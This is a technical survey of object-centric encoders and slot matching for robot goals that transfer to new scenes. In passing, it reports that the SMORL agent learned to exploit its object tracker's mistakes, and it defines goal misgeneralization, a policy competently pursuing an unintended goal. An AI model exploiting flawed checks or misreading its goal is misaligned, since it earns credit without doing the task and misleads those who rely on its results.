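# Object-Centric Scene Representations as the Grounding for Goals That Transfer to New Scenes

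## Goals stated over objects: the problem and the terms

An object-centric scene representation describes an image as a small set of separate parts, ideally one for each object in view. The usual alternatives are the raw grid of pixels and a single vector, or list of numbers, for the whole image. Researchers in computer vision and robot learning produce object-centric representations with an object-centric encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors. Each vector, called a slot, should describe one object's appearance, position, and perhaps size. Part of the interest in these encoders comes from the hope that if a robot's goal refers to objects, and the encoder finds the objects in any scene, the same goal should still make sense on a table the robot has never seen.

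One small example covers most of what follows. A robot arm stands at a table that holds a red, a green and a blue cube, and a camera views the table. A user can give the robot a goal as a sentence, "red cube left of green cube", or as a goal image, a photograph of the table as it should look at the end. The sentence allows any gap between the red and green cubes and any position for the blue one. The photograph fixes the positions of all three cubes, the arm and the shadows. A person would guess which of these details matter, but a robot needs a rule to decide.

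### Distance to a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input along with the current observation, so it can serve many tasks, while an ordinary policy serves one. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) writes a goal-conditioned policy as a function π: S × G → A, from a state and a goal to an action, with a reward r(s, g) that also depends on both. The simplest such reward is the negative distance to the goal, −‖s − g‖. Since a goal often concerns only part of the state, *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) also allows a mapping m that keeps the relevant part, which gives −‖m(s) − g‖.

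The robot has a camera, which doesn't directly give it the coordinates of the cubes. If it could read them off, a goal such as "red cube at this spot" would be easy. Three cubes on a flat table have six coordinates in total, the goal concerns two of them, and every centimetre of progress would raise the reward.

Suppose a robot compares its camera image with the goal image pixel by pixel and adds up the squared differences. If a red cube covers 400 pixels and sits 30 centimetres from its target, the two images differ at about 800 pixels: 400 where the cube is and 400 where it should be. If the robot pushes the cube 20 centimetres closer, the count is still 800. It falls only once the cube starts to overlap its target. A cloud over the window, meanwhile, changes every pixel on the table. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots the same pattern for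 a simulated point moving around a wall to a goal. The pixel distance stays at one noisy level until the point is nearly there, and even at the goal it never reaches zero, because no two images match exactly.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector from which it can rebuild the image. They then rewarded the agent for bringing the vector of the current scene close to the vector of the goal image. A real robot arm learned manipulation skills this way from images alone, without a hand-written reward for each task.

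Problems start with several objects, because reducing the distance between whole-scene vectors means matching everything in the scene at once. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), the cosine distance between such vectors puts a large weight on the robot's position as well as on the objects. With the cubes, an arm could earn reward by copying its pose in the photograph and touching nothing. Zadaianchuk and colleagues add that the agent has to master the movement of all objects together. To test how much that matters when perception is perfect, they gave a standard learning algorithm the true coordinates of some pucks as one flat list and had it move them to target positions in simulation. With two pucks, it did about as well as their own method, which pursues one puck's goal at a time. With three or four, it failed to rearrange any, while their method still could.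 Their method's policy also reads the input differently, so the experiment does not separate the two advantages, but it does rule out poor perception as the whole explanation.

### Which colour belongs to which cube

A deeper problem with a single vector is that it can fail to record which features belong to the same object. Suppose the vector has one entry each for red, green, blue, left, middle and right. When the red cube is on the left, the green in the middle and the blue on the right, all six entries are active. They are also active for the five other arrangements, including those with the red cube to the right of the green one. The vector therefore doesn't indicate whether the red cube is left or right of the green one, which is what the goal is about.

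This is a case of the binding problem, which is how a network keeps track of which feature belongs to which object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, whose combined features could equally well describe a green apple and a red pear. They regard this problem as the underlying reason neural networks generalize less well than people, and divide it into three tasks: carving the input into entities, keeping information about each entity separate, and combining the entities into new inferences and behaviour.

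A network could avoid the ambiguity by reserving an entry for each combination, such as "red on the left". Nine entries would cover three colours and three places. Greff and colleagues argue that features specific to particular objects lack a common format, so what the network learned about "red on the left" would not help with a yellow cube. Real autoencoders fall between these two extremes, and one can read the argument as describing a difficulty for single-vector models that grows with the number of objects, rather than proving that they must fail.

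Slots meet both requirements. Each object gets its own vector, which keeps its features separate from those of other objects. All slots share one layout, so a single function can compute "left of" for any two of them. Encoders can fill the slots in different ways. In slot attention, the best-known method, slots compete for regions of the image.

Instead of a single vector or slots, some systems keep one vector for each patch of the image. One of them is DINO-WM, a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state of the scene from the current state and an action. In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) report that using slots instead of such patches reduces the numbers the model has to carry by 99%. But they also note that another recent slot-based model performs worse than DINO-WM. Patches have no unit that corresponds to a cube, and a goal about cubes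 needs one.

### The same goal in another scene

The sentence can be written as a test over slots that holds if some slot i describes a red cube, some slot j describes a green cube, and i's horizontal position is smaller than j's. The test does not refer to the blue cube, the table or the number of slots, so the same test applies after someone adds three yellow cubes, changes the tablecloth or rearranges the objects.

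A goal image requires one more step, called matching. The encoder divides the image into slots too, and the agent must then decide which slot of the current scene corresponds to which object in the image. Slot-MPC, by Spieler and colleagues, pairs the slots and looks for actions that its world model predicts will bring each one close to its match in the goal image. Haramati and colleagues instead leave the pairing to the network that chooses the actions.

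The test for "red cube left of green cube" is short because the words "describes a red cube" leave out the hard part, which is connecting the phrase "red cube" to a particular thing on the table. This connection is called grounding, and the thing is called the referent. If the table holds two red cubes, or none, the phrase has no clear referent. Even "left" depends on which side of the table the camera is on.

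Describing decision problems by objects is much older than learned encoders. The standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and rules for how actions change the state and what rewards follow. In a relational MDP, the states consist of objects and facts about them, such as on(a, b) when block a is on block b. *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2011) also represents the goal as additional predicates within the state. Under the definition in *Vejde* (2025), one relational MDP covers a whole family of problems that share a description language.

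Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, used the idea to carry plans over to new scenarios of the strategy game Freecraft. They assigned values to classes of objects, so all footmen shared one value function. A plan they computed for three footmen against three enemies also beat the game's own strategy at four against four, without replanning. It narrowly lost at five against five, which they attributed to the enemies' positions, a feature missing from their model. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, applied objects to learning. Their object-oriented MDP describes a scene by classes of objects, their attributes and relations such as "touches a wall to the north". In a simulated taxi world, they compared it with a method that tracked state variables without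 objects. When the world grew from 500 states to 7,200, their agent needed 1.55 times as much experience, while the other method needed nearly 12 times as much.

Neither method had to learn its objects. Guestrin and colleagues specified them in the model, and Diuk and colleagues did the same for the taxi. For the video game Pitfall, Diuk and colleagues identified objects with a simple rule about clusters of colour. The three cubes would also have been difficult for Guestrin and colleagues' method, which assumed that the relations between objects stay fixed, because the purpose of moving the red cube is to change one. Later work such as *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) adopts a simplified object-oriented MDP and uses a learned encoder to supply the objects, so the encoder's errors carry over into the goal.

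### Two conditions for transfer

A goal transfers to a new scene when it still refers to the intended objects and the agent can bring about the intended outcome. Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose the goal is to place the red cube to the left of the green one. A robot arm may have the skill but act on the wrong referent, smoothly placing the blue cube there instead. It may also go to the correct cube but lack the skill to move it, dropping it because it is wider than any the arm has gripped before.

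A success rate alone does not separate the two, and in a familiar scene it may measure neither. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, one of these models, π0.5, completed 96.9% of its attempts with the instruction and 51.7% without it. The scene's appearance was often enough for the model to carry out the task paired with that scene in training.

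Fang and colleagues kept the scenes and changed the instructions to other feasible tasks. They counted separately how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and how often the robot finished the task. π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of trials and finished the task in 13.2%. In 60.9% it carried out the old training task instead. By these figures, most failures were failures of reference, though even after touching the right object the robot finished less than half the time. Touch is a loose measure, however, because in one group of tasks an older model's rates of touching the new target and the old one add up to more than 100%, so some trials must have counted for both.

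Holding the movements fixed gives a cleaner separation. In one test from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot had to grasp one of two objects, red or blue, at the top or the bottom of the scene. All the objects and places had appeared in training, so the robot had already learned the movements, but the test combined colours and places in new ways. The model GR00T-N1.6 grasped the right object every time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it said "red" or "blue". Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was not ignoring the colour words, and had apparently learned "red" as the name of a downward movement.

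*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found a similar imbalance in π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7. Their behavior changed strongly when directional words changed, but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not there. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) illustrates a more obvious failure, in which the salad dressing was removed from the scene and the robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. None of these models has an explicit slot for each object. Their failures are a reason to test directly whether a model identifies the object an instruction names, but they do not establish that adding slots would fix the problem.

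AI safety researchers make much the same distinction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently in new conditions, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. This excludes an arm that moves the blue cube because it cannot grip the red one.

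The difference also affects how to fix the failure. A better world model helps a clumsy arm, but it makes an arm that has mistaken blue for red place the wrong cube more reliably.

### Kinds of new scene

The difficulty of transfer depends on how the test scenes differ from the training scenes, a difference known as distribution shift. Haramati and colleagues distinguish variation in the objects' states, types and number. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) varies positions, colours, shapes and backgrounds, and adds distractors. Rearranging familiar cubes is the mildest change, and nearly every test includes it. Four other changes make the two conditions harder to meet in different ways.

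A new scene may have more objects than the training scenes, such as eight cubes where the agent learned with three. A red cube looks the same as before, but the agent has more objects to search through and more it could knock over. Success with new numbers or combinations of familiar objects is called compositional generalization.

Some new scenes differ only in appearance. The red cube looks brownish at dusk, or a checked cloth covers the plain table. The grip that worked before still works, but the encoder or the matching may no longer identify the object that "red cube" refers to.

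A new kind of object can make it unclear what a goal refers to and also require skills the robot lacks. If a red mug replaces the cube named in the goal, it is unclear whether the goal still refers to anything in the scene, and a gripper that has only closed on cubes may be unable to grasp the mug by its handle.

The last change is in how the scene is divided into objects. Someone glues the red cube to the green one, or saws the red cube in half. The encoder may also change the division by itself, putting two touching cubes into one slot while nothing on the table has changed. The question is then how many objects there are, where each one ends, and which later object is the same as an earlier one, rather than which object the goal means. These are questions of individuation, and appearance alone does not settle them. Greff and colleagues point out that what counts as an object depends on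 context and task, and that an object's identity cannot rest on its visible properties alone, giving the example of the fairy-tale prince who becomes a frog.

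## Encoders that divide an image into objects

In a system that learns from images, the encoder determines how many objects a scene contains and where each one ends before the goal is used. Anyone choosing an encoder for the table with the three cubes therefore needs to know how it divides the image. A goal that uses "left of" also requires positions, which only some encoders store as plain numbers. After the arm moves the red cube, the agent has to find it again, which is easier if the same slot still describes the cube.

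### Slot attention

Many encoders build on slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of N feature vectors, one for each patch. The encoder adds a code for each patch's position, because the patches of two identical red cubes would otherwise have identical features. It also creates K slots by drawing random vectors from a single normal distribution with a learned mean and spread.

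Several rounds of refinement follow. In each round, learned linear maps turn every slot into a query, and every patch feature into a key and a value. The score of patch i for slot j is the dot product of the key and the query, divided by the square root of their length D:

M_ij = (k_i · q_j) / √D

The score is high when the patch and the slot resemble each other. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one, then divides each patch among the slots:

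a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), where l runs over the slots

Taking the softmax over slots makes each patch's attention weights sum to one, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Locatello and colleagues describe this as competition between slots, and point out that it keeps the encoder from ignoring parts of the image. Ordinary attention takes the softmax over patches, so each slot's weights sum to one across the image, and two slots can cover the same cube while no slot covers the one beside it.

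The next step normalises over locations. Each slot's update is an average of the patch values, weighted by the slot's shares:

u_j = Σ_i a_ij v_i / Σ_i a_ij

Without the division, a slot covering a large cube would get larger values than one covering a small cube. Locatello and colleagues report that averaging also makes the method more stable. Finally, a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much old and new information to keep, combines each previous slot with its update. All slots share its weights. They used three rounds in training.

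### One round by hand

Suppose an image has only three patches, in a row. The red cube covers patches 1 and 2, and the green cube covers patch 3. Each feature consists of two numbers, redness and greenness, so D is 2. Slot A starts at (1, 0.5) and slot B at (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, we use the features directly as keys and values, use the slots directly as queries, and replace the old slot with each update.

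The score of patch 1 for slot A is (3 × 1 + 0 × 0.5) / √2, or 2.12. For slot B it is 1.06. Since exp(2.12) is about 8.34 and exp(1.06) about 2.89, slot A's share of patch 1 is 8.34 / (8.34 + 2.89), or 0.74. The same calculation gives the shares for the other patches.

| Patch | Feature | Score for A | Score for B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
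| 2 (red) | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 3 (green) | (0, 3) | 1.06 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The shares in each row add up to one. Normalising over locations means dividing each column by its total, which is 1.74 for slot A and 1.26 for slot B. Slot A's weights become 0.426, 0.426 and 0.148, and the weighted average of the three features is (2.56, 0.44). The same calculation moves slot B to (1.23, 1.77).

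Slot A began only a little redder than slot B and is now clearly red. Its share of each red patch grows from 0.74 in this round to 0.94 in the second and above 0.99 in the third. The shares can also be used to locate the cubes. The average patch number, weighted by the third round's shares, is 1.50 for slot A and 2.99 for slot B, so the red cube is to the left. The slots contain only colours in this example. In a real encoder they also contain position, but it is mixed in with everything else in a form that nobody specified.

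The two slots separated only because they started at different random values. If they had started at the same values, they would have received the same shares in every round. If the two starting values had been exchanged, slot B would have ended up with the red cube. Locatello and colleagues prove that, in general, reordering the initial slots reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. A goal therefore has to refer to what a slot contains, not to a label such as "slot 1".

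Because all slots come from one distribution, a user can also change the number of slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained an encoder with seven slots on images of at most six objects from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple solid shapes. On images with the same range of object counts, the encoder scored 98.8% on FG-ARI, which measures how well its regions agree with labelled object masks. With eleven slots, it still separated objects well in images of up to ten objects, and surplus slots stayed empty. A version trained on grey images scored 98.5%, so the method did not depend on colour.

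### What the training rewards

So far nothing explains why a slot should cover a cube rather than half of one and half of another. That comes from training, in which a decoder has to rebuild the image from the slots. It turns each slot separately into a small picture x̂_k and a mask m_k, which marks the pixels the slot accounts for. A softmax makes the masks add up to one at every pixel, and the loss is the squared error of the combined picture:

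L = ‖x − Σ_k m_k ⊙ x̂_k‖²

The encoder is trained to reconstruct the image, without labels or any information about the goal, such as whether the user cares about the red cube or the blue one. When the encoder does separate objects, it does so because a short vector can describe one whole cube more efficiently than unrelated pieces of two. The loss also depends on how many pixels an object covers. A cube of 400 pixels makes up about 2.4% of a 128 by 128 image, so blurring it away increases the loss only slightly, even if the task depends entirely on that cube.

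A poor grouping sometimes comes with a higher loss. When Locatello and colleagues trained their model on images of block-shaped puzzle pieces, one of the five runs split the images into stripes, and its reconstruction error was much higher than that of the others.

Pixels are a poor reconstruction target for realistic images. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, attribute this to colour, because an encoder can quickly reduce the error by matching colours without finding any objects. On rendered scenes of scanned household items, slot attention did about as well as a fixed grid of blocks that ignored the image. With pixels still as the target, a larger, pretrained encoder did not help and produced striped masks.

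DINOSAUR keeps slot attention but changes the reconstruction target to the features that DINO, a network pretrained without labels on a large image collection, computes for each image patch. Patches of one object tend to have similar DINO features even when their colours differ, so using one slot per object again helps reconstruction. DINOSAUR worked on ordinary photographs, and it also worked with features from three other pretrained networks, which suggests that the type of target matters more than the particular network.

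The same experiments show that lower reconstruction error can come with worse separation of objects. Seitzer and colleagues compared a simple decoder, which processes each slot on its own, with a more powerful one, which processes all slots together. On the rendered scenes, the powerful decoder reduced the error from 0.24 to 0.14, but FG-ARI fell from 66.0 to 55.7. It drew tighter outlines, which raised mBO, a score for how closely masks fit objects, from 35.0 to 42.4. In photographs, it tended to put related objects into one slot. For a goal about one of several cubes, the simple decoder is the safer choice, despite its higher reconstruction error.

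Patches also limit how fine the masks can be. The masks for photographs measured 14 by 14 cells. If a camera image spans a table one metre wide, each cell covers about 7 centimetres, which is wider than a small cube. Higher resolution helps, but the computation for slot attention grows in proportion to the number of patches, as it does to the number of slots and rounds.

### Keeping a slot on the same object

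Since the random start decides which slot gets which cube, an encoder that treats each video frame separately will keep shuffling its slots between frames. In *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021) applied slot attention frame by frame to videos of simple shapes. It scored 7.3% on a version of FG-ARI that treats each object's region over the whole clip as one piece, while their video encoder, SAVi, scored 92.8%.

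SAVi carries its slots from one video frame to the next. A predictor, in which the slots exchange information, estimates how they will have changed, and a corrector then runs slot attention on the new frame, starting from that estimate. A slot that described a red cube in the previous frame therefore starts out as the best match for the red patches, and is normally assigned them again.

A user can also give SAVi the position of each object in the first frame, as a point, a box or a mask, and the encoder uses these hints to initialise the slots. Kipf and colleagues note that a hint can indicate part of an object as well as the whole. A user can therefore direct the encoder to the objects in a goal, such as the red cube and the green one, by pointing at them.

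On realistic videos, SAVi needs more than pixels to learn from, so it is usually trained to predict optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames. Pixels that move together probably belong to the same object. Flow is less useful on a table where most things lie still. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) instead trains with sparse depth measurements, which can separate an object from its surroundings whether or not it moves. Training SAVi on eight graphics processors took about 12 hours with images of 64 by 64 pixels and 30 hours at 128 by 128.

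*Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) introduces VideoSAUR, which applies pretrained features to video. Its training target needs no depth or flow measurements. For each patch, the method computes how similar the patch's features are to those of every patch a few frames later. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities of where the patch's content has gone, and the decoder has to predict these probabilities from the slots. This is easiest if patches that move together share a slot. The target is still informative when nothing moves, because it also reflects which patches resemble each other.

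Zadaianchuk and colleagues also replaced the usual decoder, which processes every patch once for each slot and so needs much more computation as slots are added, with one that processes each patch only once. The new decoder did less to encourage slots to represent objects, and with reconstruction alone, some training runs found no objects at all. Adding the similarity target solved this.

VideoSAUR's training objective has no term that rewards a slot for staying on its object, and its slots drift over longer videos. It scored 39.5 on video FG-ARI for 6-frame YouTube clips. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on videos of up to 76 frames, where it scored 28.9. When another object almost completely hid the one a slot was following, the slot could switch to a different object.

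Their encoder, SlotContrast, adds a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. In its basic form, the loss for slot i between one frame and the next is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(sim(s_i, s_i′)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(s_i, s_k′)/τ) ]

where s is a slot in the earlier frame, s′ a slot in the later frame, sim the cosine similarity, and τ a constant that sets how sharply differences count. With only two slots and τ = 1, the loss reduces to the similarity with the other slot minus the similarity with the slot's own successor. Suppose the red cube's slot has similarity 0.9 with the slot of the same number in the next frame and 0.2 with the other one. The loss is −0.7. If the two slots trade cubes between the frames, it becomes +0.7.

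Manasyan and colleagues noticed that a network could satisfy this loss by starting from very different initial slots, without using the video. They therefore also push each slot away from the slots of other videos in the training batch. All videos begin from the same initial slots, so a slot can differ from its counterpart in another video only by describing what is in its own video. The full method scored 38.0 on the long YouTube videos, against 31.2 for VideoSAUR retrained on the same pretrained features. But its masks were less sharp than VideoSAUR's on the synthetic videos.

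The method has two drawbacks for goals that should transfer. SlotContrast learns a fixed set of initial slots, which helps each one settle on the same object every time, but unlike slot attention, it doesn't allow slots to be added later. The loss also pushes apart the slots of two red cubes from different videos, although these slots should be similar for a goal to transfer. The reconstruction target pushes them together, and it's hard to predict the net effect.

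In at least one environment, the balance seems good enough for control. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated agent that used a world model over slots to plan how to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The agent succeeded in 74.7% of attempts with VideoSAUR as the encoder, which split objects and mixed them with the background, and in 84.7% with SlotContrast. SlotContrast's slots also kept their order well enough that the planner no longer needed a separate step to pair them up, whereas Slot-MPC, which Spieler and colleagues built on SAVi, does need one. Adding the agent's own position as an input and an additional training objective raised the VideoSAUR version's success rate to 85.3%.

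### Slots with explicit positions

The encoders above learn during training how a slot records position, while others fix the layout in advance. *SCALOR* (Jiang, Janghorbani et al., 2019) describes each object with three variables: a presence variable that is one if the object exists and zero otherwise, a "where" variable for its position, size and depth, and a "what" variable for its appearance. The "where" variable amounts to a bounding box with a depth order.

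SCALOR lays a grid over the image, and each cell can propose one object. In a video, the encoder first carries over objects from the previous frame. Each has its own small tracking network, which searches near the object's last position. The encoder then proposes new objects and discards any that overlap too much with one it already tracks. The presence variables determine the number of objects, so nobody has to set it. Jiang and colleagues tested SCALOR on scenes with nearly a hundred moving objects.

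The rule about overlaps corrects for a weakness in the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction but not recognising the same object across frames. Jiang and colleagues found that, without the rule, the encoder tended to discover every object afresh in each frame and track none. Rediscovering an object is easier than finding it again among many, and the reconstruction is equally good.

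The split into "what" and "where" makes goals easy to write. When Zadaianchuk and colleagues trained an agent on simulated pucks in 2020, they used SCALOR to create practice goals. They combined the "what" part of an object in view with a random new "where" part, so each goal was to move a particular puck to a particular place. They chose SCALOR over encoders whose slots mix position and appearance because explicit positions make such goals easier to sample. The test for "left of" can likewise use the two objects' "where" parts directly.

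*Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles* (Daniel and Tamar, 2022) proposes a related design, Deep Latent Particles (DLP), which finds points of interest instead of using boxes from a grid. A small network proposes one point for each patch of the image. The encoder then chooses the positions of its particles, cuts out a small window around each, and summarises the window's appearance in a vector. The decoder generates a small picture for each particle and assembles the pictures into an image. The training loss also keeps the particles close to the proposed points. Because neither set has an order, it compares each point with the nearest one in the other set.

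The 2022 version stored each particle's position and appearance. *DDLP* (Daniel and Tamar, 2023) added size, depth and transparency, so each particle has six numbers besides its appearance: two for position, two for size, and one each for depth and transparency. The encoder can switch off particles it does not need by making them fully transparent. The background gets a single particle, which Haramati and colleagues discarded before training their agent. The depth number records only which particle is in front when two overlap. Positions are in image coordinates, which are enough to test "left of" from the camera's point of view, but a gripper needs to know where on the table the cube stands.

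*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) notes that a particle may describe only part of an object, and that one object may take several particles. A goal about the red cube may therefore concern three particles that should move together. Using more particles makes it more likely that every object has at least one, but requires more computation for both the encoder and the agent that uses it.

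For video, DDLP predicts each particle's position as a small shift from its previous one, assuming that objects move little between frames. Daniel and Tamar applied it to scenes of up to 20 objects and videos of up to 100 frames. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) drops the tracking, so the encoder no longer has to process frames one after another. The encoder keeps a particle for every patch, always in the same order, and the model filters out transparent particles only when it draws the image. The encoder trains together with a model that predicts the next frame, so the particles also have to be predictable. However, a particle's number now seems to come from the patch it started in, so keeping the same number is weaker evidence that the particle still describes the same cube after a long move.

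### Segmenters that take a prompt

All the encoders so far learn to find objects without labels, apart from SAVi's optional hints. Promptable segmenters, which return a mask for each object, are instead trained on large labelled datasets. The best-known family is Meta's Segment Anything. Its second version, SAM 2, takes clicks or boxes and then follows the selected object through a video. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that SAM 2 does not recognise categories. Somebody therefore has to point at the red cube in every new scene.

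*SAM 3* (Meta, 2025) accepts a short noun phrase, an example image or both, and returns a mask and an identity for every match in an image or video. Its training data include four million distinct concept labels. The full sentence about the cubes is more than a noun phrase, so one would prompt it with "red cube" and then "green cube" and compare the positions of the two masks. If the table holds two red cubes, it should return both without choosing between them.

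The system turns each mask into a slot by computing image features with a second network, such as DINO, and averaging the features of the patches inside the mask. The slot can also include the mask's centre and width as plain numbers. The wording of the goal affects how the scene is divided, which does not happen with any encoder trained on reconstruction. However, an object that the prompt does not mention gets no slot, even though the arm may knock it over.

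Tracking objects in crowded scenes used to take a lot of computation because each object needed its own pass through the network. SAM 3.1, an update Meta released in March 2026, processes tracked objects jointly. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that it handles up to 16 objects per pass and runs at 32 frames a second on one H100 data-centre processor. It also reports that the model needs further training for specialised fields such as medicine and is weak at handling requests in complex sentences.

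### Choosing between them

| Encoder | Position stored as numbers | Number of slots | Identity over time | Labels or extra signals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | No, but the mask gives it | Set by the user, can change after training | None | None | About 24 hours of training on 8 processors for simple scenes |
| DINOSAUR | No, but the mask gives it | Set by the user | None | None, uses a pretrained network | Coarse masks, or more patches |
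| SAVi | No, but the mask gives it | Set by the user | Carried from frame to frame | Optical flow or depth for realistic video, optional hints | 12 to 30 hours on 8 processors |
| VideoSAUR | No, but the mask gives it | Set by the user | Carried over, drifts in long videos | None, uses a pretrained network | Grows little with more slots |
| SlotContrast | No, but the mask gives it | Fixed in training | Trained for directly | None, uses a pretrained network | Less sharp masks on synthetic video |
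| SCALOR | Yes | Varies with the scene | Tracked | None | A threshold for overlaps |
| Deep Latent Particles | Yes | Fixed total, unneeded ones transparent | Tracked in the video version | None | Several particles per object |
| SAM 3 with a feature extractor | Yes, from the mask | Varies with the prompt | Part of the output | Labels, already used in training | A large network at every frame |

For three plain cubes in a simulator, almost any of these encoders will find the objects. Explicit positions are useful there, so Deep Latent Particles, which provides them and has worked in robot manipulation, is a reasonable choice. On a real table with patterned cloths and everyday objects, slot attention trained on pixels is likely to fail, and the realistic options are encoders that use pretrained features and promptable segmenters. Of these, a segmenter suits goals stated in words about objects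 with ordinary names. SlotContrast suits goal images and long manipulations in scenes with a stable number of objects, because it doesn't need object names and each slot stays on the same object.

The number of slots is worth checking before moving to a new scene. If each object gets its own slot, a scene with three cubes, the arm and the table needs five slots, and the same scene with eight cubes needs ten. A user of slot attention can raise the number, and SCALOR adjusts it automatically, but SlotContrast needs retraining because it has no initial vectors for the extra cubes. Too many slots can also cause problems. Seitzer and colleagues found that the number of slots affected whether DINOSAUR kept objects whole or split them into parts, and that a single fixed number was often wrong for a varied collection of photographs.

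## Matching goal objects to scene objects and acting on the match

When the goal is a photograph, slot order can't be used to match objects, because the red cube may occupy the second slot in the photograph and the fourth in the current scene. A hand-written rule or a trained network can pair the slots instead, but a wrong pair sends even a skilled robot arm to the wrong place.

### Matching by appearance

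Zadaianchuk and colleagues call their 2020 method SMORL, for self-supervised multi-object reinforcement learning. A goal in SMORL is a single SCALOR slot, whose "what" part identifies the object and whose "where" part gives the target position. To compute the reward, the method finds the scene object k̂ whose appearance is closest to the goal's, then measures how far that object is from the target:

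k̂ = argmin_k ‖what_k − what_g‖

r = −‖where_k̂ − where_g‖ if ‖what_k̂ − what_g‖ < α, and a fixed penalty otherwise

The threshold α handles scenes where nothing resembles the goal object, perhaps because the arm hides it. Without α, the agent would always match the goal object to the closest slot, so if the red cube fell off the table, the agent would earn reward for moving whatever looked most like the cube. In the two-puck rearrangement task, α was 1.3 and the penalty was 1.5.

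The rule works only if two views of the same object have similar "what" parts. Zadaianchuk and colleagues checked this on 3,000 detections from scenes with three pucks. The detections of each puck and of the arm formed separate clusters, except for a small group of false detections in the grey of the table. They had first used SCALOR's tracking to identify objects, but the agent learned to exploit the tracker's mistakes.

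An example shows how the rule works and how it can fail. Suppose appearance consists of two numbers, redness and blueness. In the goal image, a bright red cube (9, 1) is 10 centimetres from the left edge of the table, and a dark blue cube (1, 4) is at 50 centimetres. In the current scene, the red cube measures (8, 1) and is at 40 centimetres, and the blue cube measures (1, 5) and is at 20. Then the arm moves over the red cube, and the arm's shadow changes the cube's measured colour to (3, 0).

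| Scene cube | Appearance | Distance to the red goal cube | Distance to the blue goal cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, in good light | (8, 1) | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Red, in shadow | (3, 0) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Blue | (1, 5) | 8.9 | 1.0 |

In good light, the red goal cube clearly matches the red cube in the scene, and the reward is −30 because the cube still has to travel 30 centimetres. In shadow, the red cube is still the best match, with a matching distance of 6.1 against 8.9 for the next best. The reward stays at −30 if the matching threshold α is 7, but if α is 5, the match is rejected and the agent gets the fixed penalty, even though the cube has not moved.

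Searching in the other direction, from a scene cube to the most similar goal cube, produces a worse error. The shaded red cube is closer to the blue goal cube (4.5) than to the red one (6.1). A reward that used this match would measure the red cube's distance to the blue cube's target at 50 centimetres, so the agent would gain reward by pushing the red cube right when it should go left. SMORL does not search in this direction, but Haramati and colleagues designed a reward that uses both directions. They suspect that shading causes some of their agent's failures by making an object's colour differ between the goal image and the scene.

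### One object at a time

SMORL's policy uses attention to combine the scene's current slots with one goal slot. The goal slot supplies the query, and the scene's slots supply the keys and values. The result is an average of the scene's slots, weighted by their relevance to the goal. A small network then turns this average and the goal into a movement of the arm. The policy therefore learns its own matching, separate from the explicit one in the reward.

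Some of the attention uses fixed queries that do not depend on the goal, because the arm's position matters whichever puck has to move. With two pucks, the policy worked best with both fixed and goal-dependent queries, and removing the goal-dependent ones reduced performance more than removing the fixed ones.

During training, the agent supplements its made-up goals with hindsight experience replay, which stores past attempts and relabels them as if the goal had been a place the puck later reached. The agent can therefore learn how to reach some location even from an attempt that missed its target.

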